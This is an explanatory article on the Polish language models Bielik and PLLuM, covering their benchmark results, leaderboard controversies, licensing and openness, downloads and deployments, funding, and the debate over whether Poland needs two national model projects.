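INCLUDE takes its questions from school, university and professional exams in 44 languages, and many of them are about local law, history or culture. The team used its questions in 20 European languages. Belebele consists of short passages with multiple-choice questions, and its average covers 28 European language variants. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The Polish columns for FLORES refer to translation into Polish.

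On Belebele, v3.0 gained 14 points across Europe but only 3 in Polish, where v2.6 was already good. Translation out of Polish improved most, from 11.38 to 19.91 BLEU, while translation into Polish rose by less than 3. Polish did benefit on INCLUDE, by almost 10 points. (The v3 report's conclusion makes the translation gain look larger by comparing v3.0 with 11.25, the score of the v2 base model. The v2.6 figure is the fairer comparison.)

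Fitting v3.0 with the Polish tokenizer undoes some of this. Ociepa and colleagues report that the Polish edition's European average on INCLUDE is 53.92, about 11 points below the original's, and that its score on the Polish questions is also lower, at 64.23. It keeps nearly all of its Polish reading ability, scoring 81.22 on Belebele, so the loss seems to be more in knowledge than in comprehension.

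### Bielik and PLLuM

SpeakLeash does not list the state-funded PLLuM models on its leaderboard. Ociepa and colleagues explain that PLLuM's developers trained their models on the training portions of nearly all the leaderboard's tasks. These portions don't contain the test questions, but a model learns the format and labels from them, which would give PLLuM an advantage. As far as the team knows, no other model on the leaderboard was trained this way. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves the best-known Polish ranking without Bielik's main Polish rival, so comparisons between the two have to come from other tests.

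| Test | Bielik 11B v2.6 | Bielik 11B v3.0 | PLLuM 12B (July 2025) | Llama-PLLuM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCC (language and culture), % | 65.50 | 71.83 | 69.67 | 58.50 |
| INCLUDE, Polish questions, % | 59.3 | 69.0 | 60.6 | – |
| Polish EQ-Bench (emotions) | 73.8 | 71.20 | 55.20 | 72.56 |
| Medical specialty exams, % | 44.88 | 50.21 | 38.53 | – |
| CPTUB (implied meaning) | 3.64 | 3.73 | 3.67 | 3.53 |

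The Polish Linguistic and Cultural Competency Benchmark (PLCC) has 600 hand-picked questions on history, geography, traditions, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary. Some are multiple choice, and others require an exact date, name or term.

Bielik v3.0 answered 13 more PLCC questions correctly than PLLuM 12B. This is weak evidence that it is the better model, because chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This PLLuM model has a non-commercial licence, though. An earlier PLLuM 12B chat model without that restriction scored only 47.00, so the gap between the two families was much wider for businesses.

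Bielik's lead in medicine is more convincing. It scored 50.21% and PLLuM 38.53% on questions from the state examinations that Polish doctors took between 2018 and 2022 to qualify as specialists. Both scores are well above the documentation's 20% baseline for guessing.

Bielik v3.0 scores lower than the older v2.6 on emotional intelligence, a decline its report describes as slight. The 70B PLLuM falls between them, 1.36 points above v3.0. The small PLLuM scores far below both Bielik versions.

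CPTUB, the Complex Polish Text Understanding Benchmark, covers irony, idioms and questions with absurd or contradictory premises. Bielik and PLLuM 12B are nearly equal overall. PLLuM is better at recognising sentiment (4.36 against 3.88), while Bielik is better with set phrases (3.96 against 3.46) and trick questions (3.19 against 2.90). Trick questions, which test whether a model invents a plausible answer to a question that has no answer, are still Bielik's weakest category.

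The July 2025 PLLuM was ahead of Bielik v2.6 on PLCC, on the Polish part of INCLUDE and, narrowly, on CPTUB, until Bielik v3.0 overtook it at the end of that year. Bielik v2 was more clearly ahead in conversation. On Polish MT-Bench, v2.3 scored 8.56 and the best PLLuM, the 70B chat model, scored 6.75. PLLuM was weakest in mathematics, where it scored 2.90 against Bielik's 7.70.

These tests also qualify the claim that Bielik matches foreign models with 70 billion parameters. It scores 71.83% on PLCC, far ahead of Llama 3.3 70B (48.83%) and Qwen2.5 72B (39.17%), but in medicine it is well behind Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 61.75%. This is probably because models can learn medicine from text in any language, and larger models retain more of it, while facts about Polish television or folklore appear mostly in Polish.

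### Developers testing their own models

SpeakLeash's *Polish LLM Benchmarks* marks five tests as the project's own work: the leaderboard, MT-Bench, EQ-Bench, CPTUB and the medical ranking. All but PLCC of the five specifically Polish benchmarks in the v3 report are therefore SpeakLeash's. The v2 report had a broader selection that included LLMzSzŁ and EuroEval, a multilingual benchmark run by others, but the v3 report leaves out both.

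The PLLuM team also built its own leaderboard, which *PLLuM* (2025) describes as using public and internal datasets, with a language model judging open-ended answers. Outsiders cannot fully check its rankings because some of the data is internal. SpeakLeash publishes its test code and the commands for running it, so anyone with the hardware can repeat its measurements.

But repeating a measurement does not show whether the developers tuned the model to the test. The Bielik team chose among merged copies of v3 by their benchmark scores, and any winning score is partly luck with the particular questions. Suppose ten merged models are equally good, and chance moves their scores by a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the ten will score about 0.8 points too high on average, which is more than the difference between v2.3 and v3.0.

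This kind of selection cannot explain the 21-point rise from the first Bielik to v2.3, and the v3 base model scored below v2 despite it. But it could explain small differences near the top of the table.

The leaderboard also ranks some models unreliably. Google's Gemma 3 27B has the highest score in the v2 report's Polish MT-Bench table, 9.28, but averages 55.92 on the leaderboard, below the smaller Gemma 3 12B's 62.20. A plausible explanation is that the larger model answers in a form the scoring handles badly, perhaps because of the missing chat template. It is unlikely to know less Polish. MT-Bench is a better guide for choosing a chatbot, although its scores depend on how GPT-4 rates the answers.

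PLCC is the best outside check on Bielik's Polish. Sławomir Dadas and three colleagues published it in 2025. Bielik v3.0 answered 38 more of its questions correctly than v2.6. But the benchmark may not be independent of PLLuM. Dadas also led the work on two of the leaderboard's datasets, and Ociepa and colleagues write that those datasets were created mainly by members of the PLLuM consortium. If this connection affected the choice of questions, it more likely helped PLLuM than Bielik.

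### How Bielik compares with the strongest models

The v3 report ranks Bielik first among open models on PLCC, one question out of 600 ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. The two are effectively tied, which is impressive for a model that fits on a consumer graphics card.

The best closed models are much further ahead.

| Model | PLCC score, % |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 95.83 |
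| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.83 |
| Bielik 11B v3.0 | 71.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.00 |

Gemini got 25 questions wrong and Bielik got 169 wrong. Google's Gemini therefore contains far more knowledge about Poland than Bielik, which was trained specially for Polish. Scale can evidently make up for the small share of Polish in most foreign training data. Bielik's advantages are that it holds a lot of knowledge for its size and that its users can run it themselves.

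All of these scores date from January 2026 or earlier. Most of the models above Bielik on the Polish leaderboard came out in 2024, so the 70-billion-parameter models it ranks near are from an older generation. The tables also predate Bielik v3.1, whose optional reasoning could matter most for mathematics and trick questions.

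## Use, funding and the relationship to PLLuM

SpeakLeash publishes Bielik on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may run the model, change it, sell products built on it and pass on copies, as long as they keep the licence notices. The repositories are gated, so users must log in, leave contact details and accept terms of use before downloading the files. This restricts access little, because the licence lets anyone who has downloaded the files share them.

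Users with modest hardware can choose a compressed version. NVIDIA's *Bielik-11B-v2.6-Instruct* (2025) lists several for v2.6, including files in the GGUF format, which run on ordinary Windows, Mac and Linux computers. At roughly four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 7 GB instead of 22 GB. NVIDIA has also hosted v2.6 on its servers since September 2025, so developers can try it without downloading anything.

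People who only want to talk to Bielik can use SpeakLeash's public chat. SpeakLeash's documentation page, *Bielik-11B-v3.0-Instruct*, warns that the model has no moderation mechanism and can produce false or offensive text. A company that offers the model to customers therefore has to add a filter, such as Bielik Guard.

### How open Bielik is

The European Open Source AI Index, a public catalogue, checks which parts of each AI model its developers have released. Its entry on v3.0, *Bielik* (2026), lists a recognised open-source licence, a proper documentation page and the training-data summary that EU law requires. But according to the entry, the developers describe the training data only in outline and have released no training code or information on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

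The last two findings seem too harsh. The documentation page names the training framework, ALLaMo, which Krzysztof Ociepa wrote and which SpeakLeash describes as open source. The v3.0 technical report also includes a table of the model's architecture.

The index's criticism is still valid, because outsiders can use and modify Bielik freely but can't rebuild it from scratch. ALLaMo is a general tool that can train many different models, so repeating Bielik's training would also require the exact selection of text, the order in which the model saw it and the scripts for each run. SpeakLeash distributes many of its datasets, but this doesn't amount to publishing the final mix.

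### Downloads and deployments

In June 2026, Kondracki put total downloads at 2.8 million and said Bielik had overtaken Mistral in monthly downloads of compact models (Bstok.pl, *Polski model AI Bielik wkrótce obsłuży 50 języków*, 2026). Rzeczpospolita reported his figure of one million downloads for August and his claim that Bielik was the second most downloaded European model with open weights.

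Bielik had been downloaded 2.8 million times by mid-June 2026, an average of about 108,000 a month since the first model came out in April 2024. Downloads in August were roughly nine times that average. The public counter for v3.0's instruct version showed 248,357 downloads in a month, and SpeakLeash has many other repositories.

Download figures count file requests rather than users. If a company's test system fetches the model 50 times a day, it adds 1,500 downloads a month and no new users. A hospital could download Bielik once and give a thousand employees access to it. People who use the public chat or NVIDIA's service aren't counted. The figures show that many developers are trying the model or building it into something, but much of a ninefold jump probably comes from automated downloads.

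Proste Pismo ("Simple Letter"), a clearer example of practical use, uses Bielik to rewrite official letters in plainer Polish, for example for older readers. Researchers at Adam Mickiewicz University built it with Poznań City Hall and the Poznań Supercomputing and Networking Center. According to Bstok.pl, the tool also helped simplify text on the website of Poland's presidency of the Council of the EU. The task suits a small Polish model because the original letter supplies the facts, so the model needs good Polish more than broad knowledge, and because the city can keep residents' personal data on its own machines.

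NVIDIA offers Bielik to developers as a hosted service, and TheLion.ai, a Polish health start-up, announced in August 2024 that it would train Bielik v2 further to create a medical model. Kondracki sees the greatest need in fields where the law protects state, banking or medical secrets, because organisations there often cannot send their data to an outside service.

### Who pays for Bielik

Volunteers do much of the work, and public grants of computing time cover the training. Kondracki wants Bielik to stay free and expects sponsors, patrons and businesses to pay for its development. He complains that public money can take 11 months to arrive. That is about the time between the releases of v3.0 in December 2025 and v3.1 in November 2026.

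He also criticizes private investors. Some funds are interested in technology based on new research but expect a quick return. He told the news site WNP.pl that they have to accept risk, sometimes with large sums. Otherwise, he warns, teams may move abroad.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are in short supply. Training v3.0 on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 52,000 GPU-hours, based on the speed the team measured for the 7B model and adjusted for v3.0's larger size. That would take eight and a half days on the 256 GPUs that trained the first Bielik. The planned model is about ten times larger, so training it on the same text would occupy these shared machines for 12 weeks, not counting experiments and failed runs. In 2024, Open Future counted several hundred modern GPUs in Poland's public research institutions, while Meta expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of that year.

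More computing power is planned. AGH University (2024) announced that the government would allocate almost 70 million złoty to an "AI factory" at Cyfronet. The resulting project, Gaia AI Factory, has a total budget of €70 million, which Cyfronet says Poland and the EU share equally. Kondracki wants Poland to have AI gigafactories, which are much larger computing centres. He argues that they would support models for medicine and law and keep some of the revenue and taxes from AI services in Poland.

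Some people object to state funding for Bielik. In July 2026, users of the Polish link-sharing site Wykop discussed an article under the heading *Bielik mógłby dogonić Mistrala w pół roku. Ale nikt tego nie finansuje* ("Bielik could catch up with Mistral in half a year. But nobody is funding it"). In one of the most popular comments, a user mocked the head of a "private company" for wanting more public money, although SpeakLeash is a foundation that gives its models away and already receives public computing time. Another user objected that the public bears the risk while private owners take the profits, which is a fairer worry because companies can build paid products on Bielik without giving anything back.

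### PLLuM, the state-funded family

Six public institutions founded the PLLuM consortium in November 2023:

- Wrocław University of Science and Technology, which led it;
- NASK, a state research institute for networks and cybersecurity;
- the Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences;
- the Academy's Institute of Slavic Studies;
- the National Information Processing Institute (OPI);
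- the University of Lodz.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs gave the PLLuM consortium 14.5 million złoty for work until the end of 2024, then replaced it with a new consortium, HIVE AI, led by NASK. Radio Kielce reported that Cyfronet and the Centre for Information Technology, a government IT body, joined at that point. OPI PIB puts the cost of HIVE AI at 18,983,055 złoty for February to December 2025, which brings the two-year total to about 33.5 million. NASK's *Development and pilot implementation of large language models in Polish public administration* describes the change as a move from research to implementation.

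PLLuM's models range from 8 to 70 billion parameters and, like Bielik, build on foreign open models. NASK's *Advancing Polish language models* offers the PLLuM models for download, along with a public chat and a guide to writing prompts.

Some versions carry a non-commercial licence because of the text they were trained on. The team could use more material for research models than for models that businesses may use. At first it gathered all the openly licensed Polish text it could find, 8 billion words, but Open Future reports that training on this alone gave insufficient results. Dozens of institutions and publishers agreed to provide more, mostly for training only and without an open licence. The models built on Meta's Llama are also subject to Meta's licence.

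PLLuM's main customer is the government. By August 2026 it was running in mObywatel, the state's app for citizens, and in two ministries, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny”* (2026). Gdynia uses it to handle residents' questions, Międzyzdroje to analyse documents and extract data, and the Lubusz regional government for internal work. As with Bielik, nobody knows the full extent of its use, because organisations can install it without telling the developers.

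A more ambitious tool, a legal assistant for officials, was still being tested that month. Testers enter a legal problem, receive two or three answers and mark the one closest to current law. When asked about registering a foreign same-sex marriage, the assistant cited court rulings and a regulation that had taken effect the day before. Its anonymisation function worked less well, removing every date in a document, including the date of issue. The official who signs a document remains responsible for it.

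By late September, NASK considered the legal search and anonymisation modules ready. It expected to deliver the assistant within weeks to the Prokuratoria Generalna, the office that represents the state in court, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe* (2026). NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, expected a version of PLLuM that understands images in a Polish cultural context before the end of the year, according to Forsal.pl's *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku* (2026).

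### How the two projects compare

| | Bielik | PLLuM |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | SpeakLeash and Cyfronet | Public institutions, led by NASK since 2025 |
| Paid for by | Volunteers' time, sponsors, public computing grants | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Main text sources | Web crawls, open collections, some agreements | Research collections, dozens of agreements, web crawls |
| Practice requests | Mostly translated or generated | Many written by hired experts |
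| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Varies; some versions non-commercial |
| Intended users | Mainly businesses | Mainly public administration |
| Largest model | 11B | 70B |

Kondracki likes to compare PLLuM to a cathedral and SpeakLeash to a bazaar. The terms come from an essay by Eric Raymond, which contrasts software built to a plan by a small group with software that grows from the contributions of anyone who wants to help. Open Future found that outside organisations tended to trust PLLuM more because established institutions backed it, which helped it sign agreements for text. SpeakLeash, however, could start without a grant and keep going when no funding arrived, whereas PLLuM's first grant lasted only a year.

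In *Entrepreneurial strategies for national large language models*, Sułkowski and Ulatowska (2025) treat the projects as two ways of pursuing digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. They used interviews, documents and trials of the models in set scenarios. This method is well suited to describing how each project works, but less suited to showing which form of organisation is better, because the projects also differ in money, staff and customers.

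SpeakLeash and PLLuM have been connected from the start. In August 2023, people from SpeakLeash and from the institutions that later formed PLLuM published a joint manifesto for an open Polish model. The University of Lodz, which signed the letter of intent with SpeakLeash, was a founding member of PLLuM. Poznań has deployed PLLuM and helped build Proste Pismo on Bielik.

Cyfronet is the strongest link between Bielik and PLLuM. It trains Bielik with SpeakLeash, and its *HIVE AI* describes Cyfronet's role in the PLLuM programme as acquiring, cleaning and evaluating data. Both projects therefore have access to the same expertise, though they do not necessarily share their text.

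### Does Poland need its own models?

The main objection is that American and Chinese models already converse very well in Polish, so it is unclear why anyone should build two smaller ones that give worse answers. Rotkiewicz put this to Marek Magryś, Cyfronet's director, in an interview published in December 2026. Benchmarks support the premise, since Google's Gemini scores far higher than Bielik on knowledge of Poland.

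Magryś compares the Polish models to forklifts and the American ones to container ships, which can both carry a ream of paper but are meant for different loads. He argues that neither Poland nor Europe has the money for models as large as the American and Chinese ones, but that smaller models can handle specific tasks, such as working in a particular European language or with specialist terms. Companies can also run them on their own servers and keep control of their data. Magryś has a stake in the question because his centre works on both Bielik and PLLuM.

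The argument about money explains why Polish models are small, but not why anyone should build them. Keeping data in-house is a good reason to use a model with open weights, but not necessarily a Polish one. A Polish law firm worried about confidentiality could run Llama, Qwen or Mistral itself.

The argument about specific tasks is stronger. Kimi K2 Thinking ties with Bielik on Polish culture but would take up about 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, compared with 22 GB for Bielik. Among models that fit on a single graphics card, Bielik has an advantage in Polish, and the edition with the Polish tokenizer is even cheaper to run. Bielik did not have that advantage on the team's own reasoning test, and a new foreign model could close the gap in Polish too.

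Developers interviewed by Open Future gave two further reasons. The first is that people who train models take what they learn to other Polish employers and projects. The second is protection against rising prices and lost access. A company can keep using an open model it has already downloaded, but the model's maker may not publish the next one. Mistral, for example, decided not to release its strongest models openly, contrary to its earlier declarations. Bielik offers only partial protection as long as it is built on a foreign model.

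These reasons justify keeping the ability to build models in Poland, but they do not make Bielik or PLLuM the best choice for someone who wants a general assistant and does not mind using a foreign service.

### Two projects or one

The case against two projects is that they duplicate much of each other's work when resources are scarce. Both collect and clean Polish text, prepare example requests for training, and are now developing models that recognise Polish dishes, places and customs in pictures. A single project could devote all the computing time and annotators to one model.

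Defenders reply that having several models preserves a variety of perspectives, an argument already made in the 2023 manifesto. The projects also serve different users, and if one loses its funding or makes a bad technical choice, the other can continue. Competition may help too, as each model family has at times overtaken the other on Polish tests.

Training a second model is also fairly cheap. At an assumed price of 12 złoty per processor-hour, the 52,000 hours of main training for v3.0 would cost about 620,000 złoty, less than 2% of the cost of the ministry's two projects. Even if experiments raised that several times over, merging the training runs would save little. Gathering text and writing good examples takes far more human labour, so sharing the text and examples would make more sense than merging the teams. But most owners who gave text to PLLuM allowed only the consortium to use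 it, so SpeakLeash would need their permission to train on it.
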